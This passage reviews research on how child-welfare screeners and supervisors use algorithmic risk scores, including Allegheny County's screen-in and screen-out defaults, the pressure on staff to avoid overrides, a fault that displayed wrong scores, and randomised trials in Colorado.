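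Workers also liked designs that listed what the model had and hadn't considered. Six of eight found one such list helpful, and six of seven thought it would be at least somewhat helpful to see factors they might have missed. But they wanted to see the weights and the records behind each factor too. When shown the example "this is the mother's fourth referral," one screener asked what was in the report, because all four calls could be about the same incident, which even an accurate contribution bar wouldn't show.

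They were less keen on a curve showing the range of scores a family might plausibly have. A few thought a wide range would prompt them to read the file more closely, but most found the curve unhelpful. Two supervisors would have used only its peak, two screeners distrusted the tool for reasons the curve didn't address, and another expected to be "even more confused." They liked a notice that a case was unusual, with the reasons, better than the curve. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low because the child's services were in another county and missing from the data. Staff had to screen that referral in despite the score, and a warning about missing records might have helped them see why it was low.

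Allegheny's workers disagreed about a display of similar past cases, which Larimer's staff had turned down. Six of nine thought it would be at least somewhat useful, partly because it could make decisions more consistent or help justify them. Others feared it would entrench old biases. One supervisor rejected the idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

This objection also applies to the score, because the model's weights come from what happened to other families too. Taken strictly, it would rule out experience as well, since a screener who recognises a custody feud is relying on earlier feuds. The supervisor has a stronger case against the kind of similarity the display used. It matched families on records such as referrals and jail bookings, and two families can have the same number of each but little else in common.

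Workers also split over feedback on their past decisions. Four of six expected it to be at least somewhat helpful, but two others didn't want it and feared that management would use it against them. A supervisor suggested counting only what happened within 90 days, because a child might enter care much later for a reason nobody could have foreseen, such as a single mother's death.

### Practice for beginners

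Another approach is to give people practice at disagreeing with the score. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, ran a randomised online experiment in which novices made child maltreatment screening decisions using a model's predictions. The practice was fast and nothing was at stake. The researchers wanted to teach people "critical use", the ability to weigh a prediction against information available to them but not to the model.

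After practising, the novices disagreed with the model in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their written explanations show that they learned when to rely on the model's predictions by drawing on the narrative of each case, which the model could not use.

This matters for hotlines because *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that newer workers seem to follow scores more closely than senior ones. Practice might give newer workers some of the senior workers' habits without years of real referrals. But some of those habits may be mistaken, such as discounting repeated reports too heavily, and newer workers could learn these as readily as the good ones. The participants were also not screeners with a caller on the phone and a supervisor waiting.

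### Whether an explanation leads to better decisions

Researchers who study decision aids separate trust in a tool from what people do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as not following right advice. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other by the same amount.

Suppose a screener and the score disagree on 100 referrals, and each is right on 50. She follows the score on 20 of them, chosen more or less at random, and makes 50 correct decisions. The county then adds a convincing explanation, and she follows the score on 60, still at random. She is right on 30 of those and 20 of the other 40, so she still makes 50 correct decisions despite following the score three times as often. If the explanation helped her choose when to follow the score, so that the score was right on 40 of those 60,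 she would also be right on 30 of the other 40, for a total of 70 correct decisions.

Explaining the score could lead screeners to rely on it too much. Kawakami and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which explanations had this effect, even when the algorithm made large errors that people might otherwise have noticed. Explaining a tool's faults can have the opposite effect. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment with 234 people, outside child welfare, in which participants practised finding errors in an AI system. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the system, but participants relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on.

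One Allegheny supervisor expected that a list of the factors behind a score would provide better evidence for overriding it if the top factors seemed irrelevant. That is a sensible use of the list, but a team that has already made up its mind could search the same list for a factor to dismiss.

A screener given a perfect explanation could learn that the score is high because of the girl's age and the boyfriend's time in jail, but she would still have to judge whether the grandmother's help is enough this week. All five Allegheny workers the researchers asked agreed that the tool predicts a different kind of risk from the one they assess.

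Explanations seem most useful for finding errors in the data, where they help screeners decide whether to believe the score. A list of how much each input contributed to the score, grouped by person, could have shown whether the jailed father's records had raised his child's score. It could also have shown the supervisor who saw a score drop from 14 to 7 which input had changed.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test explanations or training with working screeners. The closest is the trial in *Better Together?*, which tested access to a score. The example screen in its appendix lists each child's score (16, 15 and 17) and highlights the highest. A chart below shows the removal rate at each score. The trial did not separate the effect of showing workers these details from the effect of giving them the score.

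## Override rules and the pressure on supervisors

A list of the factors behind a score might help an Allegheny supervisor decide whether to believe it. But for about a quarter of referrals, a rule in the software sets the decision to screen in by default, because the score is high enough and a child in the home is young enough. The supervisor can change the decision, but she has to explain why in writing.

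### How the rules changed

The rule began in August 2016 as a "mandatory screen-in." Allegheny County put the phrase in quotation marks in its list of frequently asked questions because supervisors could override the default. Only the removal model's score counted towards the threshold, so a referral could score 20 for repeat calls without triggering the rule. The county chose the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse.

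The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the threshold as above 18, but the department's 2024 brief gives it as 18 or higher.

The second version of the model came with a new rule, the high-risk protocol, which added a condition about age. The county later added a low-risk protocol, which sets the decision to screen out. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe both as they stood in April 2019. At that time, the high-risk rule included 16-year-olds, but the on-screen message read "Children Under Age 16."

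The county changed the low-risk protocol again on 26 October 2019, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, by Stanford researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023). In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the limits shown in the last row below.

| Rules as of | Default to screen in | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|
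| August 2016 | Removal score of about 18 or more | None |
| April 2019 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 1 to 10 and all children aged 12 or older |
| April 2024 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Score of 1 to 12 and all children aged 7 or older |

The high-risk protocol hardly changed after 2019, but the low-risk protocol became much broader. If a referral about a nine-year-old with no siblings had scored 12 in April 2019, the supervisor would have seen the score and decided for herself. In April 2024 the software would have set the decision to screen out. The referral about the hungry seven-year-old could never fall under the low-risk protocol, because his sister is two. Its score of 16 is also too low for the high-risk protocol, so the supervisor is free to decide.

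The county's current web page on the tool gives no thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 limits still apply.

The screen shows a protocol's label instead of the risk score, so a supervisor who would close a borderline referral at 18 but not at 20 cannot tell which score it received.

The workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed remembered a protocol that automatically screened in high-risk referrals with a child under three, but none of the versions the county published has that age limit. The workers may have been thinking of field screening, a home visit to decide whether a formal investigation is needed. The county already required such visits for households with a child under seven, and in 2016 it lowered that age limit to four.

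### What happens in an override

Suppose a neighbour reports that a ten-year-old spends an hour alone at home after school. The screener runs the tool, which gives the referral a score of 19 because of the family's long history and labels it high-risk. She thinks the complaint is minor and recommends closing the referral anyway.

When the supervisor opens the file, the software has already set the decision to screen in. She agrees with the screener that the referral should be screened out, so she changes the decision. The software then requires her to write a justification in an open text box. The referral closes, and her decision is included in the overrides that an internal analytics team discusses at a monthly meeting. If she had kept the default, an investigator would have visited the family and she would not have had to write a justification.

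Vaithianathan and colleagues call these defaults "nudges," which steer people towards one option but leave them free to choose another. Nudges most influence people who are in a hurry or have no strong opinion. Kawakami and colleagues say the designers meant the writing step to add friction and make workers reflect. The text box was also supposed to let workers report scores that looked wrong.

Requiring a written reason makes some sense. A supervisor who knows that the child's aunt lives next door can write that in a sentence. If she can't think of anything to write, her objection may be little more than habit. But the effort can also discourage a supervisor who has a good reason. The two supervisors the researchers watched made a decision about every six minutes, so two minutes of writing would add a third to the time each decision takes. Workers called the process tedious, and the researchers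 concluded that some of them may follow the high-risk protocol partly to avoid the extra work.

The April 2019 rules required written justification for overriding the high-risk default. Vaithianathan and colleagues say that supervisors could also override the low-risk default, but they don't mention a written explanation. Supervisors may therefore have had less to do to investigate a low-risk referral than to close a high-risk one.

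### An unspoken limit

Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they had attended or heard about the monthly meetings on overrides. None of them knew whether the analytics team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but they felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure that most high-risk referrals go to an investigator.

Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgment. One worker described a typical case, in which the allegation is minor and nobody sees a safety concern, but the family's records trigger the protocol. The screener asks, "do I have to assign this?" The worker talks it through with the screener, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

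The formal answer to the screener's question is no, but in practice the worker's answer depended partly on what the analytics team might think. Kawakami and colleagues don't report that management punished anyone for overriding too often, and this may never have happened. Still, an unstated limit could discourage more overrides than a published one, because a supervisor who doesn't know the limit may stay well below it to be safe.

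The pressure also affected how workers saw each other. When a supervisor rejected a screener's recommendation and followed the score, one screener guessed that the supervisor might want to "align with directives from administration." The supervisor might have just disagreed with the screener, but the monitoring made that harder to believe.

### Feedback that went nowhere

In 2018 the county planned to let workers report scores that seemed wrong or surprising, and said its researchers would review every such referral anonymously. This could have made overrides useful to the people who maintained the model, because a supervisor could give them facts they didn't have, such as that a father on the referral had moved abroad years ago.

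Several years later, workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they usually heard nothing back when they gave feedback. One supervisor thought the written explanations were a waste of time, and another participant said "there's no point" in giving feedback. When replies did come, some workers found them unhelpful, dismissive or hostile, and one said they tended to end up "explaining to you why the score is actually right."

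The researchers report only the workers' side of these exchanges. Some of the replies were probably correct, since workers held several mistaken beliefs about the model's inputs. But a score can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to one family, so defending the calculation may not address the worker's concern. If the supervisor says the father is abroad, telling her that the model weighted his records as intended doesn't help.

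Workers said they had fewer critical discussions about the tool with colleagues than before. They also believed they disagreed with it less often, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they had given up on improving it. Managers who saw only the number of overrides could easily mistake less frequent disagreement for growing trust.

### Complaints from the investigators

When a supervisor follows the high-risk protocol against her own judgment, a caseworker has to investigate the referral. The caseworker may spend weeks on, for example, a complaint that a child spends an hour alone after school. Caseworkers don't see the risk score, so they can't tell why such a referral was screened in.

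One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers had complained about such referrals. The supervisor called the situation "tricky" because it was hard to explain the decision to someone who never sees the score. Several workers wanted the tool to give reasons they could pass on to the people affected.

The complaints could also influence decisions about referrals that no protocol covered. The researchers watched the same supervisor close a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. A family's chance of being investigated may therefore depend slightly on investigators' workload, which is unrelated to the child's safety.

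One screener thought the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if staff only followed the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince provide figures for a rough check. They grouped referrals less than about two weeks apart into episodes and counted each child in an episode as one record. In their study period after October 2019, staff screened in 10,002 records from general referrals and closed 928 that fell under the high-risk protocol. Investigating all 928 would have increased the number of records screened in by about 9 percent.

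The screener may also have been thinking of high scores below the protocol's threshold. Staff closed another 2,562 records in the "high" category, which had no default. Investigating those too would bring the increase to 35 percent, which would be a lot of extra work but still less than the screener estimated.

Of the high-risk records that staff screened in, 51 percent led to services or were connected to a case that the agency already had or reopened, compared with 38 percent in the "high" category. Caseworkers therefore could not fairly say that high-risk referrals were generally weaker than others. But their complaint was about the referrals that a supervisor would have closed without the rule, and no published figure covers those separately.

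### How often supervisors overrode the default

County sources and the later evaluation give four figures for how often staff followed the high-risk default. The percentages in the last column were calculated by subtraction, except for the quarter, which is the reported figure.

| Period | What the source counted | Screened in | Not screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to August 2017 | Referrals with a "mandatory" score | 63% | 37% |
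| December 2016 to November 2018 | Referrals marked for automatic screen-in | 61% | 39% |
| Early use, in a 2018 study | Mandatory screen-ins that supervisors overrode | about 75% | about 25% |
| From late October 2019 | Children's episodes under the high-risk protocol | 82% | 18% |

Allegheny County gives the first-year figure in its answers to frequently asked questions. Its Department of Human Services reports the 61 percent in a footnote to its evaluation summary as a concurrence rate, the share of marked referrals in which staff followed the default recommendation. The two figures cover overlapping periods and are nearly the same.

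The 61 percent figure covers the period from December 2016, when the rule for producing a score changed, to November 2018, just before the second version of the model replaced the first. Under the old rule, the tool produced a score only if the county already had a record for one of the children, so a newborn whose parents had long histories could go without a score. Under the new rule, a match for any child or adult on the referral was enough.

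The one-quarter figure comes from a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in its 2024 brief. The study's data must come from the tool's early use, but the county reports that 37 percent of mandatory referrals were not investigated in the first year, so the date alone doesn't explain why the study's figure is lower. The study might cover a shorter period in which supervisors overrode less, but it seems at least as likely that it used a different definition.

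Field screening could explain the gap. Suppose that, of 100 marked referrals, staff fully investigated 61, closed 14 after a home visit, and closed 25 without one. The investigation rate would be 61 percent, but a researcher who counted only closures without a visit would report that supervisors overrode a quarter. The county's sources don't confirm this explanation. The two versions of the threshold are less likely to explain the gap. If the 61 percent covered only scores above 18, while the study also included 18s, the county's figure should show fewer overrides, unless supervisors were more willing to override the highest scores.

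The later figure of 82 percent isn't strictly comparable with the others. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted each child, so a family with four children counted four times. They also had to allow for changes in how the county recorded closely spaced referrals and new reports about families with open cases. The pandemic began a few months into the period. Still, the rise from 61 to 82 percent is large, and it fits the workers' impression that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

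### Signs that the rule mattered more than the score

If supervisors were simply taking high scores more seriously, investigations should also have become more common just below the threshold. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the later period with January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had a tool. They used the later model to determine which category each earlier record would have been in.

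| Category | Screened in before the tool | Screened in from late October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% |
| High | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% |
| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% |
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% |

Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated the top two categories at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the rate rose by 31 percentage points in the top category, which had a default, and by one point in the second. This suggests that the default changed decisions much more than a high score did on its own.

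The default seems to have made less difference at the low end of the scale. Screen-ins fell by about 12 points under the low-risk protocol, and by more than nine points in the low category, which had no default. Supervisors still investigated nearly one in five of the records that the low-risk protocol marked for closing. They may find it easier to override a default when the override leads to a visit, because closing a referral risks missing a child in danger.

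This comparison does not isolate the rule's effect. About three years separate the two periods, the county changed other practices, and families in the top category had higher predicted risk than those in the category below. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the surrounding policies. Comparing referrals that scored 17 with those that scored 18 would provide stronger evidence.

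### The county's reasons for defaults and monitoring

The county can reasonably argue that a default makes decisions fairer between families. Without one, supervisors can treat two similar families differently because one worries about long histories and another discounts them. A default gives both families the same starting point, and a supervisor who departs from it has to say what is different about that family. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that supervisors' decisions used to be surprising, and that staff had become a little more consistent since the tool arrived.

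The evaluation of the first version neither supports nor refutes that impression. It examined 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the launch and found no evidence of greater consistency. The county noted that a group that small could probably reveal only very large changes. The evaluation also came before the high-risk and low-risk protocols, so it can't show how those rules affected consistency.

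Allegheny County also has a good answer to the fear that staff can't go against the score. In its 2018 answers, it pointed out that supervisors had full discretion, and that they had investigated only 63 percent of the "mandatory" referrals and screened in about 30 percent of referrals with the lowest scores. The 2024 brief likewise says that supervisors regularly override the defaults. The later figures support this, since 18 percent of high-risk records didn't lead to an investigation.

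An agency also needs to know whether staff are using a tool it has paid for. Supervisors who never override may have stopped reading the referrals, but if they override most of the time, the threshold may be wrong or staff may be ignoring the score. A sudden rise in overrides could also reveal a software fault, like the errors in identification numbers that affected scores in the tool's first months. The county's child welfare leaders have reviewed monthly quality reports since the launch, which seems sensible for a new system that affects whether a family is investigated.

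None of these reasons requires leaving supervisors to guess what rate is too high. The county could tell them that it has no target, or publish one and defend it. It could also review a sample of referrals in which staff followed the default, so that needless investigations get as much attention as questionable closures. Kawakami and colleagues recommend developing measures of decision quality with workers, who may notice when a measure creates a bad incentive.

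### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two offices each receive 100 high-risk referrals and override the default of investigating in 20 of them. In the first office, supervisors think 80 families need a visit, so they investigate those and close the other 20 cases. In the second, supervisors think only 55 families need a visit. They close the 20 clearest of the remaining 45 cases and investigate the other 25 because they are worried about the monthly meeting. Both offices report a 20 percent override rate, but the second investigates 25 families whose supervisors don't think they need a visit.

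An override rate above zero shows that supervisors can refuse the default and sometimes do. Kawakami and colleagues' interviews establish that supervisors also sometimes wanted to refuse but didn't, though neither the interviews nor the override rate shows how often.

Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated about 51 percent of the records that would have fallen under the high-risk protocol, compared with 82 percent afterwards. If nothing else had changed, the tool and its rules would account for about 31 extra investigations per 100 such records. The score may have persuaded some supervisors, while others may have been complying with the rule or avoiding paperwork. These figures don't show how many acted for each reason.

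Even the estimate of 31 extra investigations per 100 depends on the baseline. The county's earlier research, which used older referrals and the first model, found that staff had screened out only one in four of the highest-risk children. From that baseline, the rate would have risen from 75 to 82 percent, or seven extra investigations per 100. The 51 percent baseline is probably better because it comes from the period just before the launch and uses the later model, but the gap between the two shows how uncertain the estimate is.

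To measure unwilling compliance, the county would need to know what workers thought before they saw the default. It may already have some of that information because, according to the 2024 brief, screeners complete the risk and safety fields before they generate a score. In the study by Chouldechova and colleagues, screeners rated each case's risk and the severity of its safety threat on separate scales from 1 to 3, and the system multiplied the two ratings. Screeners' decisions followed these ratings more closely than the AFST score.

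The county could therefore count the referrals that a screener rated low on both measures but a supervisor sent to an investigator under the high-risk protocol. The count would overstate the pressure on supervisors, since some would have disagreed with the screener anyway. A steady rise in the count would still be a better warning sign than a fall in overrides, because overrides could also fall if the model improved.

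### A score with no default in Colorado

Douglas County, Colorado, required no action based on the score, so teams could go against it without an override. When one team closed a neglect referral that scored 19, the caseworkers gave their reasons aloud and moved on. In Allegheny, a score of 19 would have triggered the high-risk protocol if the child was the same age as the boy in the invented referral. The supervisor would have had to write down the reasons for closing the referral, and the decision would have counted towards the monthly total.

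Caseworkers in Douglas County did not have to keep an override rate down, and they had less reason to treat a high score as an instruction. Still, one team worried that a supervisor might overrule them.

A drawback of Douglas County's approach is that the teams' reasons for dismissing a score can be studied only because researchers filmed the meetings. In Allegheny, supervisors must write down a reason every time they override the high-risk default. Allegheny could use those reasons to check, for example, how many referrals that supervisors closed as custody disputes were followed by another referral in which the child had been injured. Workers might also find the text box less pointless if they saw the results.

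## Whether disagreeing with the score improves decisions

A supervisor's written reason for an override explains why she disagreed with the score, but doesn't establish whether she was right. Researchers had an unusual chance to examine this in Allegheny County, because a software fault in the AFST's early days caused some screeners to see the wrong scores.

### Wrong scores on the screen

During the fault, some of the software's searches of the county's databases wrongly returned zero. If this had happened with the hungry seven-year-old, the tool might have counted no earlier referrals instead of two, and shown a score of 9 instead of 16. The screener would just have read about both referrals in the Data Warehouse, but she could not have seen from the screen that the tool had missed them.

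In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. In each case, staff had seen a score and could close the referral if they chose. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

A 2022 follow-up by the same researchers, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that most of the errors were only a few points. Across 10,946 referrals, the screen showed the correct score in only about 22 percent, too low a score in 53 percent and too high a score in 24 percent. Discussing the referrals that should have carried the county's "mandatory" flag, the researchers write that only 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error could remove the flag from a referral near the threshold, and more than two-thirds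 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the flag lacked it.

To see whether staff followed the wrong scores, the researchers compared referrals with similar displayed scores. Among those with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in for investigation almost 60 percent of the referrals that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, the two shares would have been the same.

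For the referrals that should have had the flag, staff also screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated overestimated referrals much like correctly scored ones. At the top, they were less likely to investigate referrals that the software had flagged by mistake, but they still screened in 57 percent of them, compared with 66 percent of all flagged referrals.

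The investigation results also suggest that staff had good reason to go against the low scores. The investigators hadn't seen the scores. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15 percent of the others.

### Did screeners notice the errors?

De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers had corrected for the incorrect scores, probably because they could still see the right information in the records. But the decisions don't show that anyone noticed an error, because workers who never looked at the score and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern.

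Staff made different decisions once the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it altogether. In the follow-up's data, the screen-in rate for referrals that qualified for the flag rose from 65 percent before the launch to 77 percent afterwards. The rate for other referrals fell from 61 to 49 percent. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a gradual trend is a less likely explanation.

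It's harder to explain why the rate after the launch was as high for referrals whose flag was missing. Most of them still had fairly high scores, which may have been enough. The researchers also suggest that the tool had made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool could have influenced a decision even when its score for that family was wrong.

The fault also didn't affect families at random. A search that wrongly returns zero makes no difference for a family with no records, so the fault could distort scores more for families with long histories. In the follow-up, the researchers predicted the size of the error from other information about each referral much better than chance. Families whose risk was underestimated therefore differed from the others in ways that could have led staff to investigate them anyway.

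The follow-up tried to allow for this with a logistic regression that compared referrals with the same recalculated score and adjusted for the month, the worker and the types of allegation. The odds that staff would screen in a referral were about 1.7 times as high when its score had been underestimated as when it was correct (95 percent interval 1.5 to 1.9).

When the displayed score was too low, staff investigated families more often than other families with the same correct score. Correcting the error would not explain this, because staff who worked out that a displayed 9 should have been a 16 should have treated the family like any other with a 16. The difference suggests that these families were in more trouble than even the correct score indicated. The odds that an investigation would lead to services or a reopened case were also about 2.8 times as high for them.

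Timing could also explain some of the difference. The researchers recalculated the scores later, and staff had sometimes changed the listed alleged perpetrator by then. If an investigation prompted the change, the recalculated score would reflect information the screener couldn't have had. The researchers thought such changes were unlikely to affect the scores much.

There is much less evidence on mistaken flags, because there were only 41. In the regression, staff seemed more likely to investigate these families than similar families without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but together they suggest that the flag caused some needless visits. This fits with Allegheny's supervisors later saying they felt pressure to follow the default.

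### Experienced and newer workers

Many of the staff in these studies had learned to screen referrals before the county had a score, and knew how to read the records themselves. The follow-up doesn't show whether people hired later would have handled wrong scores as well. Its regression controls for differences in how strict workers were, but doesn't test whether experienced workers were better at dealing with wrong scores.

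*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that newer workers tend to follow scores more closely. This gives some reason for concern, because workers who rely heavily on the score are more exposed to its errors during a fault like Allegheny's.

But when the score is right, the same habit could help. Senior workers may disagree with the score because they are skilled at judging callers, or because they have old habits that the score could correct. How closely their decisions match the score doesn't show which reason applies.

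The design of the screen may also matter. If Allegheny's screen had listed the reasons for the score, including that the family had no earlier referrals, a screener who had just read two earlier referrals might have noticed the error. She might also have trusted the list and never opened the records.

### The children nobody visits

When screeners refer a case for investigation, researchers can usefully check that decision by looking at whether the investigator opened a case, but they have no such check when staff close a referral without an investigation. This is a problem for every study of whether screeners should follow a score.

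Suppose two screeners each receive 100 referrals and send 40 to an investigator. In both groups of 40, investigators find 20 families who need help. But the first screener closed 5 referrals in which a child was in danger, and the second closed 25. The two look equally good in the agency's records of investigations, because those records don't cover closed referrals.

Repeat calls and removals can't show how much danger a child was in when no one investigated. Repeat calls depend on who decides to report, and removals rarely happen without an investigation. Even when a child gets a visit, the help that follows can hide how much danger the child was in.

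Different measures of accuracy can give conflicting results. After Allegheny introduced its tool, the share of investigated referrals that led to new services rose from 14 to 17 percent, according to the follow-up. But Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reported that the tool and the policies around it may have slightly decreased accuracy on one measure.

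Researchers can partly solve this problem by randomly choosing which decisions screeners make with a score, then measuring harm in records that cover every child, whether or not anyone visited them.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomized trial of showing risk scores to screeners in a large, unnamed Colorado county. The February 2026 version of their paper, *Better Together?*, covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning and screened in roughly 30 percent of referrals. The software randomly assigned whether the teams could see a household's score, and normally kept that assignment if somebody reported the family again.

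The score used past records, and nothing from the current call, to predict whether a child would be removed from home. Teams didn't have to look at it, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to count visits that began at least 30 days after the household entered the trial. They left out the first month because an investigation can itself lead to medical care. The table shows six kinds of visit that research has linked to abuse or neglect. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

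| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Visits related to substances | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Visits coded as maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

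All six fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For injuries, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

The main result combines the six kinds of visit into one index of harm. Children whose teams could see the score were 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not this way of combining them. Most of the other ways they tried gave similar results, and the weakest result, from a simple count of visits, had a p-value of 0.10.

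The fall was largest among the children with the most hospital visits for these reasons. The share of children in the worst-off one percent of the whole sample was 1.5 percent without the score and about 0.6 percent with it, a difference of roughly 20 children. That result is statistically stronger, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

A check within the trial supports the idea that seeing the score mattered. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have a score, the team tried to open it and couldn't. These children's outcomes were similar to those of children assigned to have no score.

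The trial found no significant effect on repeat referrals or removals. For removals, this is weak evidence of no effect, because the trial was so small that it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change.

Vaithianathan, who helped build the Allegheny and Douglas County tools, also led development of the tool tested in this trial. Her research centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the trial is part of a wider research programme she leads with Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills registered the trial publicly and took their main outcomes from hospitals, which makes it harder for anyone's hopes for the tool to influence the result, but a trial run entirely by people with no link to the developers would still be valuable.

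### The same number of visits, to different families

Teams investigated at the same rate with the tool as without it, both overall and among high-scoring children, so the drop in injuries did not come from investigating more high-scoring families. With or without the tool, teams were about as likely to investigate a family with a high score as one with a low score.

Screeners sometimes have good reasons to disagree with the score. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history, and rules one out for others. About 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

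Grimon and Mills argue that teams with the score chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence comes from children whose referrals the teams closed. Random assignment made families whose teams had the score similar at the start to families whose teams did not, and closing a referral meant no investigation in either group. If the children in one group's closed referrals turn out to be safer, that group's teams must have been better at deciding which referrals to close.

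When the score was visible, children on closed referrals were 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index, though the interval just includes zero. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it hadn't. The investigators didn't know which families had a visible score, and they recorded injuries separately from the hospitals.

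The most informative comparison is among children who scored 20 and whose referrals teams closed. Their later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average if the team couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above if it could. The p-value is 0.07, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But it suggests that teams who knowingly disagreed with a score of 20 usually had a good reason, while some teams who never saw the score missed children in danger.

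Investigating a child in danger instead of a safe one can reduce harm only if the visit leads to protection or support. The trial's results therefore also suggest, indirectly, that well-chosen investigations benefit some children.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, regardless of the workers' judgment. They generously assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children outside this group whom workers had investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, the algorithm alone did not clearly do better than workers who had the score.

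They also found little to gain from a softer rule like Allegheny's high-risk default. Once teams could see the score, the high-scoring children they screened out had about average levels of later harm, so forcing those investigations would have imposed a large burden for a small benefit. This finding comes from a county where teams discuss every referral, and Allegheny's supervisors might be worse at choosing which children to screen out.

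### What the team notes reveal about attention

If teams didn't learn from the score whom to investigate, it must have helped in some other way. Grimon and Mills suggest that it summarised the family's history and left teams more attention for what had changed. A team that sees a score of 17 doesn't have to work out how serious a long file is, so it can ask whether the new call describes the same problem or something worse.

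Teams mentioned siblings, other children or custody in their discussion notes 4.1 percentage points more often when they had the score (p = 0.059). They also used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often (p = 0.039).

This is weak evidence that teams thought harder about the allegation. The list of time words includes "past", "history" and "last", which a team might write while reviewing old records that the score already summarised. Teams may also have mentioned other children more often because the screen listed a score for each child. A separate analysis sorted the notes into 131 topics and used the topics to predict whether a team had the score. Its AUC was about 0.55, only slightly better than guessing.

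The pattern of benefits fits the explanation better. Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. Help with the records should matter most in these cases. But these children also had more harm to prevent, so a tool that helped in a different way could produce the same pattern.

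Teams with the score didn't have noticeably shorter or longer discussions, so if they paid more attention to the allegation, they must have spent less time on something else.

### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Its motive was similar to Allegheny's. When Vaithianathan's team scored old referrals, they found that staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children and screened in many of the lowest-scoring ones.

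Fitzpatrick and colleagues evaluated the trial. Grimon and Mills describe a 2022 version of the results, in which discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. Because of the pandemic and its design, the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

Families' later outcomes were hard to compare partly because the county assigned the tool to teams on particular days rather than to families. A family's score could be visible on one referral and hidden on the next. If each team had an even chance of having the tool, a family with three referrals would have a seven in eight chance of coming before a team with the score at least once. Most of the families being compared would then have had some exposure to the tool.

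Douglas County offers a fair test of whether the score changed decisions, and the score changed them a little. The test can't show whether those changes were improvements, or whether caseworkers who explained away a score of 19 were right.

### Morning and afternoon teams

The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied began using its score on 16 December 2021, but a technical limit kept it from the afternoon teams. Their January 2026 paper uses records from October 2020 to September 2023, with about 130,000 observations, each for one child on one referral. Its main regressions use only 6,845 observations, so the full count overstates how much larger the study is than the trial.

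The paper describes its method as difference-in-differences, which compares the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions so that any lasting difference between the two sessions cancels out. This method requires reliable records of both sessions from before the launch. The county lacked those records, and the authors say in their discussion of limitations that they could not make this comparison.

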